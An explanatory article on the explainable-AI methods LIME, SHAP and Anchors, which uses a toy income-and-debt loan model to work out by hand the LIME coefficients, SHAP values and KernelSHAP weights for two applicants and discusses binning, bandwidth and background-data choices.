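# LIME, SHAP and Anchors: explaining a model's predictions, and what is lost when numeric features are binned

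## What is being explained, and the loan example

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into methods that help people understand why a machine-learning model produced a given output. LIME, SHAP and Anchors are three such methods. In their general form, they work on a trained model by repeatedly changing its input and recording the outputs, and they need no other information from it. All three also work on text and images, but much of their everyday use is on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. A tabular model takes one row and returns a number, such as the probability of default or a decision coded as 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".

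A *black-box model* is one that people can query for predictions without knowing how it produces them. The supplier may keep the workings secret, or they may be open to inspection but too large to follow. Both kinds are common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, a third of all AI use cases came from third parties. The most common type of model, with 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which are easy to follow one at a time but not when several hundred are combined.

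A model's predictions need explaining even when it tests well. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the ID number would score well in validation but could then fail on new patients. Its accuracy score would not reveal the fault, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction would.

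### The loan model

With a real black-box model nobody has the correct explanation to hand, which makes it hard to tell a good explanation from a plausible one. A model small enough to calculate by hand avoids the difficulty. Suppose that a lender decides on loans from two features, income (in thousands) and debt (as a percentage of income). Both range from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, and they are independent, so an applicant's income carries no information about the applicant's debt. The model is:

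f(income, debt) = 1 (approve) if income > 60 and debt < 50; otherwise 0 (refuse).

Forty per cent of applicants have an income above 60, and half of those have debt below 50. The model therefore approves 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of applicants, and its average output is 0.2. Of all applicants, 30% fail on income alone, 20% on debt alone and 30% on both.

Two applicants serve as test cases:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Output |
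|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 22 | 1 (approved) |
| B | 55 | 22 | 0 (refused) |

The loan model is a rule that fits on one line, so no lender would need machine learning for it. We treat the rule as unknown, build an explanation from the model's outputs alone, and then compare that explanation with what the model does.

### Local and global explanations

A *local explanation* explains one prediction, such as B's refusal. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, associates global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers who want to know the reason for a credit decision.

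Global and local explanations cannot replace each other. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in the LIME paper that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all near a particular case, or the other way round. In the loan model, debt determines the outcome for everyone with an income above 60, so any global description has to include it. But for an applicant with an income of 20, changing the debt alone would never alter the refusal.

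The standard for both kinds of explanation is *fidelity*, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces the model's own outputs. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the model is right about the world. If a hospital's model relies on ID numbers, a faithful explanation has to report them, even though they make no medical sense. Similarly, "an income above 60 would have led to approval" correctly describes how the model treats B, but a pay rise might not make B more likely to repay.

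### Three forms of answer

In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains any model's prediction by fitting a simple, readable model in the neighbourhood of that prediction. The simple model is a *surrogate*, meaning a model fitted to imitate the black-box model, usually near one case. In the common version, the surrogate is a weighted sum of a few terms, and the weights are the explanation. The paper gives the example of a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu. Sneezing and headache have weights in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. These weights explain the diagnosis only to the extent that the surrogate imitates the model accurately around that patient.

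Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They placed LIME and five other methods in a single family and proposed measuring a feature's importance by its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the model's average output and divides it among the features. A feature's *SHAP value* is its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average risk of a disease is 10% and one patient's predicted risk is 15%. Age might account for +2 percentage points, blood pressure for +4 and current medication for −1, which add up to the 5-point difference.

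SHAP values and LIME coefficients are both *attributions*, numbers given to each feature for its part in a prediction. They can look identical on a bar chart, but they mean different things. A SHAP value is a feature's share of a fixed total, while LIME coefficients are terms in an approximation and don't have to add up to a fixed total.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the weighted sum with an if-then rule. It argued that readers cannot tell which other cases a linear explanation, such as LIME's, applies to. In a model of film reviews, the word "not" may receive a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader who applies that weight to "not good" will predict the wrong output. An *anchor* is a rule that the explained case satisfies and under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction. Its *precision* is the share of perturbed samples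 (artificial variants of the case) satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained case. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

One of the paper's demonstrations uses a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. For one borrower the anchor was a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan" whatever the other features were. For a borrower with a score between 649 and 699, the rule also needed a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000 to predict "good loan" with the required precision of 95%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe Anchors in a footnote as an improved version of LIME. Anchors did develop from LIME, but it gives a sufficient condition rather than a list of weights, and neither can be derived from the other.

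### Perturbed samples, background data and bins

A *perturbed sample* is an artificial case, made by changing feature values, that is given to the model to get a prediction. For example, if A's debt stays at 22 but the income changes from 62 to 35, the loan model returns 0. One sample reveals little, so the methods usually generate hundreds or thousands and summarise the outputs. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. *Run-to-run variation* is how much the explanations differ when the method, the case and the model stay the same and only the random seed changes.

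SHAP also needs *background data*, a set of cases that supply substitute feature values. To measure what income contributes, SHAP has to compare predictions with and without income, but most models cannot accept a row with a missing value. The missing value is therefore usually filled with values from the background data, and the outputs are averaged. The background data might be all past applicants or only the approved ones, and this choice determines which group A's prediction is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that every attribution method depends on some choice of this kind, and that an attribution has meaning only in relation to that choice.

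Filling in values also causes a problem when features depend on one another. Combining an applicant's real loan amount with someone else's monthly repayment may produce a loan that could not exist. Replacements can come from everyone, or only from cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that these two methods agree in general only if the features are independent.

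Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, tested how correlated features affect explanations. They generated artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, fitted four types of model, and compared the importance rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the ranking built into the data. Over 500 repetitions, the rankings agreed almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.20, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. Some of that disagreement may not be the explanation methods' fault, because the rankings were compared with the process that produced the data and not with the fitted models. If a model relied on the wrong feature, a faithful explanation of it would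 have counted as an error. The result still matters for credit data, in which few features are independent. Income and debt in the loan model are independent by construction, so correlation between them can't explain any errors there.

*Binning*, or discretisation, replaces a numeric value with the interval it falls in. Equal-width bins divide the range into intervals of the same length. *Quantile bins* each hold the same share of the data, such as a quarter for quartile bins or a tenth for decile bins. Suppose that eight people have incomes of 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 45 and 100. Four equal-width bins from 0 to 100 would hold five people, two, none and one. Quartile bins would hold two people each, and the top bin would run from somewhere above 30 to 100. In the loan model every value is equally likely, so in theory a quarter of applicants fall in each of the intervals 0–25, 25–50, 50–75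 and 75–100, and the equal-width bins are also the quartile bins.

Bins allow short, readable conditions such as "income between 50 and 75", but the Alan Turing Institute lists the need for bins as a limitation of Anchors because they can lose information. LIME can also use bins, through a *same-bin indicator*, a variable that is 1 if a sample falls in the same bin as the explained case on a given feature and 0 otherwise.

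### How people use the methods now

SHAP is used much more widely than the other two. Among the firms in the Bank of England survey that used AI, 81% used some explainability method and 64% used Shapley values. Only general feature-importance rankings, at 72%, were more common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite international guidance under which insurance supervisors could allow an insurer to use a complex model only if it also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME.

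Practice in medical research is more mixed. Of the 22 studies in the 2026 review *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* that applied a specific explanation method, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, also from 2026, 45 studies used simple feature-importance rankings, nine used SHAP and one used LIME. Of the 169 studies of kidney disease in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 153 reported no dedicated explanation method.

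Anchors is the least common of the three. *XAI-Arena* (2026) covers five widely used methods, including SHAP and LIME but not Anchors. Anchors is still the standard example of a rule-based explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) describes practitioners with tabular data as choosing between attributions and rules, and cites Anchors for the rules. Some researchers run all three on the same problem, as in *Prediction of birthweight with early and mid-pregnancy antenatal markers utilising machine learning* and *Explainability in action*, which compares methods on four healthcare datasets.

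### What a good explanation of A and B would convey

A's approval depends on both conditions, so an explanation should give the income threshold of 60, the debt limit of 50, and A's distance from each. A's income is only 2 thousand above the threshold, so a fall of just over 3% would turn the approval into a refusal. A's debt, at 22, could double without changing the decision. "High income and low debt" would be a true account of the decision, but A could not tell from it how easily the approval could be lost.

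B was refused only because their income of 55 is 5 thousand below the threshold. Their debt of 22 already meets the other condition, so paying it off would not help. But an explanation that left out debt would mislead B about how to get approved, because an income above 60 leads to approval only if debt stays below 50.

The two applicants have the same debt but differ by 7 thousand in income, and the model gives them opposite decisions. A reader comparing the two explanations should be able to tell that income made the difference and that the decision changes at 60 thousand, not just somewhere between 55 and 62 thousand.

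## Fitting a local model with LIME

The tabular version of LIME needs a model to query, a case to explain and a dataset that shows which values each feature takes. The dataset need not be the model's training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives formulas for the method's output at its default settings. These formulas can be used to calculate the explanation of A's approval by hand.

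### From bins to coefficients

LIME starts by splitting each numeric feature into quartile bins and recording the mean and standard deviation of the data in each bin. In the loan example, A's income of 62 falls in the 50–75 bin, and A's debt of 22 falls in the 0–25 bin.

LIME then generates perturbed samples by picking one of the four bins for each feature, with equal probability, and drawing a value inside it from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. LIME runs the model on each sample and stores the output. For a classifier, the output to explain is the probability of one class. The loan model's outputs of 1 and 0 can be treated as approval probabilities of 100% and 0%.

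The surrogate does not use the sampled values themselves, only their same-bin indicators (1 in A's bin, 0 in any other). LIME also gives each sample a weight:

weight = exp(−m / (2v²))

Here m is the number of features on which the sample lies in a different bin from A, and v is the *bandwidth*, a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls as m grows. Five possible samples, weighted with v = 1.22, would look like this:

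| Income | Debt | Model output | Same income bin as A | Same debt bin as A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 53 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 71 | 83 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The first two rows have the same indicators and the same weight, although the model approves one and refuses the other. Numerical distance from A affects the weight only through the bins. If debt stays in A's bin, incomes of 49 and 1 both get a weight of 0.72, while an income of 74 gets the full weight of 1.

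Finally, LIME fits a weighted ridge regression to the indicators. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d, one for each of the d features, that minimise

Σᵢ weightᵢ × (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ(β₁² + … + β_d²)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for sample i and the z's are that sample's indicators. The first part measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the outputs, with more weight on samples that share A's bins. The second part is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. The coefficients are the explanation.

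Because LIME draws each feature separately, its samples lose any correlation between features. If the loan amount and the monthly repayment always fell in the same quartile in the real data, three quarters of LIME's samples would pair quartiles that never occur together. LIME still fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for these samples.

LIME also samples from the whole range of the data, so only about 312 of the 5,000 samples, or one in 16, fall in both of A's bins. The same samples could be used to explain any other applicant, because only the indicators and weights depend on the case. How local the explanation is therefore depends only on the weights.

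### The default settings

The documentation of the LIME library, as of June 2026, mostly matches the settings that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed:

| Setting | Garreau and von Luxburg | LIME library |
|---|---|---|
| Bins per feature | 4 (quartiles) | 4 (quartiles) |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bandwidth for d features | √(0.75d) | 0.75√d |
| Surrogate | ridge regression, λ = 1 | ridge regression |
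| Feature selection | none | automatic, up to 10 features |

The two bandwidths look alike but differ. With two features, the paper's is 1.22 and the library's is 1.06, so anyone reproducing the paper's numbers has to set the bandwidth by hand.

Both bandwidths are wide. A sample that differs from the case on every feature still gets 51% of the full weight at the paper's value and 41% at the library's, however many features there are. With 20 features, a sample that falls in a different bin from the case on one feature loses only 3% or 4% of its weight. The default explanation is therefore closer to an average over the whole dataset than a reader might expect from the word "local".

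With 5,000 samples and λ = 1, the penalty would shrink A's coefficients by only about 0.15%. In the paper's tests, shrinkage became visible when λ was of the same order as the number of samples.

If a user asks for six features or fewer, the LIME library adds features to the surrogate one at a time. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. A feature missing from the chart may therefore have a small, nonzero coefficient.

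### The explanation of A's approval

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they give a formula for those values. The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, that the local model is fitted without a penalty, and that the case lies within the range of the data. To bring the error below 0.05 with 95% probability for the loan model, the theorem requires about 10¹⁶ samples, which is far too many to be practical. The formula is still useful, because in their experiments the coefficients from runs with 5,000 samples already centred on the values it predicts.

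The formula is simplest when the bandwidth is so large that every sample has nearly the same weight. With p bins per feature, it becomes:

coefficient = p/(p − 1) × (mean output in the case's bin − overall mean output)

For A, the means are easy to calculate if we assume that values are spread evenly within each bin, although LIME actually draws them from a truncated Gaussian. In the income bin 50–75, 15 of the 25 units lie above the threshold of 60, so 60% of the samples there meet the income condition. The table shows the share of samples that the model approves in each combination of bins.

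| Debt | Income 0–25 | Income 25–50 | Income 50–75 | Income 75–100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 25–50 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 50–75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The mean output is 0.3 in A's income bin, 0.4 in A's debt bin and 0.2 overall. With four bins, p/(p − 1) is 4/3, so the coefficients are:

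- income between 50 and 75: 4/3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.133
- debt between 0 and 25: 4/3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.267

The intercept is 0.1. A lies in both bins, so the surrogate's prediction for A is 0.1 + 0.133 + 0.267 = 0.5, while the model's output is 1.

Other settings change the numbers only slightly. At the paper's default bandwidth, the coefficients are 0.145 and 0.279, and the surrogate predicts 0.52. With the truncated Gaussian, about 65% of the samples in A's income bin would be above 60, and the large-bandwidth coefficients would be 0.157 and 0.275. Random sampling alone changes each coefficient by roughly 0.015 between runs.

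The gap between 0.5 and 1 has two causes, which become visible when the surrogate's four possible predictions stand next to the model's actual approval rates:

| Sample lies in | Surrogate's prediction | Share approved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| both of A's bins | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A's income bin only | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| A's debt bin only | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| neither | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Most of the gap comes from binning. The model approves only 60% of the samples that share both of A's bins, and the indicators cannot distinguish A from the 40% it rejects. The remaining 0.1 arises because the surrogate adds the two features' effects, whereas the model requires both conditions at once.

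The library returns the surrogate's prediction for the case along with the coefficients, so a user can make this comparison for any model. It also returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For A, R² would be about 0.13, which is very low for an explanation of a one-line rule. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that, in a modified version of LIME, the surrogate's error at the explained case does not generally vanish, even when the model is linear.

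### Reading a coefficient

At a large bandwidth, a coefficient is the mean output in the case's bin minus the mean output in the other bins. The factor 4/3 converts a comparison with the overall mean into a comparison with the other three bins. For A's income, the mean is 0.3 inside the bin and (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.167 outside it, a difference of 0.133. So across all levels of debt, the model approves samples with an income between 50 and 75 about 13 percentage points more often than samples with other incomes.

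That statement is correct, but it doesn't imply that A's chances would fall whenever A's income left the bin. They would fall to zero if the income dropped below 50, but an income of 80 would keep the approval and put A further from the threshold. The single coefficient averages over both directions.

The coefficient is not a slope either. Suppose a model's output is income plus debt, so that each extra unit of either adds one. Garreau and von Luxburg's result for linear models gives coefficients of +16.7 for A's income and −50 for A's debt. The debt coefficient is negative because A's debt is low and so adds less to the output than a typical debt would. Someone who read the sign as the direction of the effect would wrongly conclude that more debt lowers the output.

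The order of the coefficients can also mislead. Debt's coefficient is twice income's, so a bar chart would put debt first, although A is much closer to the income threshold than to the debt limit. The coefficients don't reflect either distance. LIME gives the same coefficients for A's approval and B's refusal, because B's income and debt fall in the same bins as A's.

A coefficient also describes the model rather than the world. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a framework for assessing explanation methods, Sokol and Flach (2020) point out that most explanations are not causal and that users need to be told so.

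### Choosing the bandwidth

With two features, LIME compares A's income bin with the other income bins separately at each level of debt, then takes a weighted average of the four differences. The difference at A's own level of debt has a weight of 1, and each of the others has the weight of a sample that differs from A on one feature. The income coefficient therefore mostly reflects people with debts like A's when the bandwidth is narrow, and people at every level of debt when it is wide.

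| Bandwidth | Weight if one feature differs | Income | Debt | Surrogate's prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.50 |
| 1.22 (paper's default) | 0.72 | 0.145 | 0.279 | 0.52 |
| 1.06 (library's default) | 0.64 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.59 |

These values leave out the penalty. A narrower bandwidth brings the surrogate's prediction closer to the model's output of 1, but the prediction can't rise above 0.6, the approval rate among samples that share both of A's bins.

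In the loan model, a high income never counts against an applicant, and both coefficients stay positive at every bandwidth. In other models, a coefficient's sign can depend on the bandwidth. Suppose that being in A's income bin raises the output by 0.3 when debt is in A's bin but lowers it by 0.2 in each of the other three debt bins. The income coefficient would be +0.16 at a bandwidth of 0.5 and −0.04 at the paper's default. Both are correct, but the first mostly describes applicants with A's level of debt, while the second describes applicants in general.

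Garreau and von Luxburg found such a reversal in practice. They trained a kernel regressor, a model that predicts from a case's similarity to stored examples, on a wine dataset. They then ran LIME 100 times at each of a range of bandwidths, and the coefficient of one of the four plotted features changed sign as the bandwidth changed. They call this worrying because a user who sees only one setting would take the sign as a fact about the model.

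The paper recommends a large bandwidth and considers the default satisfactory. With a very small bandwidth, samples outside the case's bins have almost no weight, so the penalty dominates and the coefficients shrink towards zero. The paper attributes this shrinkage to the unpenalised formula, but that can't be right in general, since it also proves that the coefficients of a linear model do not depend on the bandwidth. For A, with 5,000 samples and λ = 1, the penalty would halve the coefficients at a bandwidth of about 0.27, far below either default.

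A large bandwidth, however, lets the model's behaviour far from the case affect the explanation. For example, the model refuses an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 22, and would refuse them at any level of debt, so a local explanation should give debt no influence. At the paper's default bandwidth, LIME gives debt a coefficient of +0.24, because low debt helps applicants with higher incomes. The paper shows the same effect in a decision tree trained on a function with a single bump. Far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, LIME still gave a feature a large coefficient if the case and the bump fell in the same bin for that feature. The researchers expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, and suggest that weights based on more than the bins might reduce them.

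No formula determines how wide the neighbourhood should be. The chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* argues that any definition of the neighbourhood is arbitrary without prior information, and that defending one becomes much harder when a model has many features. It makes sense to report the bandwidth with the explanation and to try a narrower and a wider value. If a coefficient changes sign between them, the explanation should state that the feature's effect depends on the other features, and should not give either sign alone.

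### What LIME gets right by construction

For any bounded model whose output is the sum of two functions, LIME's coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for those functions, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty. The explanation of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is therefore the average of its trees' explanations. For a boosted classifier, this additivity holds for the raw score, which is a sum over trees, but not for the probability that the library normally explains. Additivity also means that the coefficients for "refuse" are those for "approve" with the signs reversed, and it limits how much a small change in the model's outputs can change the explanation.

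LIME also gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that the model does not use. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a wine-quality model that ignored the last six features, and all six coefficients were zero up to sampling noise. This property depends on LIME drawing each feature separately, which is also what makes some of its samples unrealistic. Suppose a lender's data includes a postcode score that is strongly correlated with income, but the model uses only income. Applicants with a high postcode score would be approved more often in the real data, but the two features are independent in LIME's samples, so the postcode score gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise.

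A zero coefficient doesn't guarantee that the model ignores a feature, because binning can also produce a zero coefficient for a feature the model uses. An unused feature gets a coefficient of zero, but it can still change the other coefficients, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of columns. Adding 18 columns that the loan model ignores would reduce A's coefficients from 0.145 and 0.279 to 0.134 and 0.268.

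## Dividing a prediction among features with SHAP

LIME's surrogate predicted about 0.5 for applicant A, although the model's output was 1. SHAP leaves no such gap, because its values for income and debt must add up to the difference between A's output and the average, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. SHAP uses A's exact income and debt, so it doesn't need bins, although people can also apply it to binned data.

### From partial knowledge to a SHAP value

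The method starts from a *value function*, v(S), which is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The known features keep the applicant's own values, and the others take values from the background data. If the background is the whole population of applicants, the four possible sets give these values for A:

- v(none) = 0.2, the model's average output.
- v(income) = 0.5, because an income of 62 meets the income condition and half of all applicants have debt below 50.
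- v(debt) = 0.4, because a debt of 22 meets the debt condition and 40% of applicants have an income above 60.
- v(both) = 1, the model's actual output for A.

What income adds depends on whether debt is already known. Alone, it raises the expected output from 0.2 to 0.5. After debt, it raises it from 0.4 to 1. SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order for A | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
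| income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| debt, then income | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| SHAP value (average) | **0.45** | **0.35** |

B has the same debt but an income of 55, which rules out approval. So v(income) and v(both) are 0, while v(none) and v(debt) stay at 0.2 and 0.4.

| Order for B | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| income, then debt | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
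| debt, then income | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| SHAP value (average) | **−0.30** | **0.10** |

A's values sum to 0.8, which is A's output of 1 minus the average output of 0.2. B's values sum to −0.2, which is B's output of 0 minus the same average.

For M features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in square brackets is the amount j adds when the features in S are already present. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that contain just one.

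Unlike LIME at its default settings, SHAP gives the two applicants different explanations. It also ranks A's income above debt, the reverse of LIME's order, because it uses A's exact income of 62 instead of grouping A with people earning between 50 and 60, whom the model refuses.

### Where 0.45 and 0.35 come from

A SHAP value of this kind is also an average over comparisons with single members of the background data. There are four types of applicant to compare with:

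| Compared with someone who | Share of applicants | A: income | A: debt | B: income | B: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meets both conditions | 20% | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| fails on income only | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fails on debt only | 20% | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| fails on both | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

Income gets more credit than debt for A's approval only because more applicants fail on income alone than on debt alone. A's small margin above the threshold has no effect on the result. B's positive value for debt comes entirely from comparing B with applicants the model refuses for debt alone.

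The SHAP values in the table also depend heavily on the background data. If the lender compared B only with approved applicants, income would get −1 and debt 0, which would explain much more clearly why the lender refused B but approved others. Against the same background, both of A's values would be 0, because A's output would equal the average. Both backgrounds are valid, but the chart needs a label identifying the one used.

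### Why this formula and no other

Many rules could divide 0.8 between two features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for a given value function, only his formula meets four conditions. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set them out for model explanations:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the output minus the average output, with nothing left over.
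- *Symmetry*: two features get the same value if they add the same amount to every set of other features. If the loan model required debt below 40 instead of 50, 40% of applicants would meet each condition, and A's income and debt would get equal values.
- *Dummy*: a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set.
- *Linearity*: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs.

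Using a single order would satisfy efficiency, since either row of A's table adds up to 0.8, but the answer would depend on which feature came first. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. A decision tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four groups are equal in size, so the average prediction is 20. An older method, which they call the Saabas method, follows a patient down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40, whereas SHAP gives each 30.

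Now suppose the model also adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The new tree splits on cough first, and the Saabas method gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough has become more important to the model, yet its attribution has fallen from 40 to 25. SHAP raises cough's attribution from 30 to 35 and leaves fever's at 30. SHAP has a property that Lundberg and Lee call *consistency*, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, the feature's attribution must not fall. They derived the Shapley formula from consistency and two other conditions that correspond roughly to efficiency and dummy.

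Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point rise in the original tree between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. This is weak support for SHAP in general, because the two symptoms play identical roles in the example and many other rules would also split the rise equally.

The uniqueness proof holds for whichever value function is chosen, so it does not determine how to calculate the expected output when some features are unknown. Researchers disagree about how to do this.

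### What the values leave out

An applicant with an income of 99 and a debt of 22 would get the same SHAP values as A, because 99 and 62 both meet the income condition. An applicant with an income of 61 and a debt of 49 would also get those values. The values don't show the threshold of 60 or how far A's income is from it. B's values would be the same if B's income were 5. The loan model has only four possible SHAP explanations. Applicants who fail on debt alone get 0.15 for income and −0.35 for debt, and those who fail on both get −0.10 for each.

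The size of a value is also a poor guide to what an applicant would have to change. B's income gets −0.30 and needs to rise by just over 5 thousand. Someone with an income of 10 and a debt of 90 gets only −0.10 for each feature, but is much further from approval on both.

The SHAP values are insensitive to distance here because the model's output jumps from 0 to 1. SHAP values depend on the model's outputs, so if the approval probability rose smoothly with income, incomes of 62 and 99 would get different values. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. If the output were income plus debt, A would get 62 − 50 = +12 for income and 22 − 50 = −28 for debt. As with LIME, the minus sign does not mean that more debt would lower the output.

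Even a complete set of correct SHAP values for one applicant is consistent with many models. Suppose that a lender approved people with incomes between 45 and 85 and debt below 50. The income condition would also admit 40% of applicants and the debt condition 50%, so A would again get 0.45 and 0.35. But this model would refuse A after a pay rise to 90. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. It defines an explanation as informative only if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. By that definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow.

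*SHAP interaction values*, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, recover part of the missing structure by separating what each feature contributes by itself from what two features contribute only in combination. For A, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, which leaves 0.3 for income alone and 0.2 for debt alone. For B, income contributes −0.2, debt +0.2 and the interaction −0.2, so the income shortfall cancels the benefit of low debt. A reader could infer from these numbers that the conditions work together, but not where the thresholds are.

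### KernelSHAP: a regression over sets of features

The loan model has four sets of features to evaluate. A model with twenty features has 1,048,576, and each additional feature doubles the number. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) cites a proof that exact SHAP values are #P-hard to compute for general models, so no efficient method is known and one is unlikely to exist. Software for black-box models therefore usually approximates the values.

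Lundberg and Lee found a way to do this with a weighted linear regression, which they named KernelSHAP. Each row of the regression stands for one set S. It has a 1 for every feature in the set and a 0 for every other feature, and the target is v(S). KernelSHAP finds the φ's that minimise

Σ k(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φⱼ for the features j in S)]²

where the weight of a set containing s of the M features is

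k(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

and C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set. The regression therefore has to reproduce both the average output and the actual output exactly. Programs either impose these two results as constraints or replace infinity with a large number such as a million.

For A, the constraints fix φ₀ at 0.2 and make the two SHAP values add up to 0.8. The two remaining sets each have a weight of 1/2, so the quantity to minimise is

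½ × (0.3 − φ_income)² + ½ × (0.2 − φ_debt)²

Replacing φ_debt with 0.8 − φ_income turns the second bracket into φ_income − 0.6. The minimum is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, so φ_income is 0.45 and φ_debt is 0.35, the same values that the Shapley formula gives.

The regression resembles LIME's, but here a 1 means that the feature has the applicant's exact value, not just a value in the same bin, and a 0 means that the calculation averages over background values. KernelSHAP also has no penalty on large coefficients. The two methods weight their rows very differently, as an example with ten features shows:

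| Features that match the applicant | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight at Garreau and von Luxburg's default |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.51 |

LIME's weights fall steadily down the table, while KernelSHAP gives high weights to sets that contain nearly all the features or hardly any, and very low weights to those in between. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as heuristic and show that only the Shapley weights produce values with their three properties. That matters to someone who wants those properties, but it doesn't show that LIME's weights are wrong for describing a neighbourhood, which is a different task.

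The exact match at A is also weak evidence that a sum describes the model well. When only income is known, KernelSHAP's fitted sum is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, while the true expected output is 0.5. When only debt is known, the sum is 0.55 instead of 0.4. As with LIME's surrogate, a sum fits the loan model's "and" badly, but here the infinite weights prevent any error at A, so the error appears when only one feature is known.

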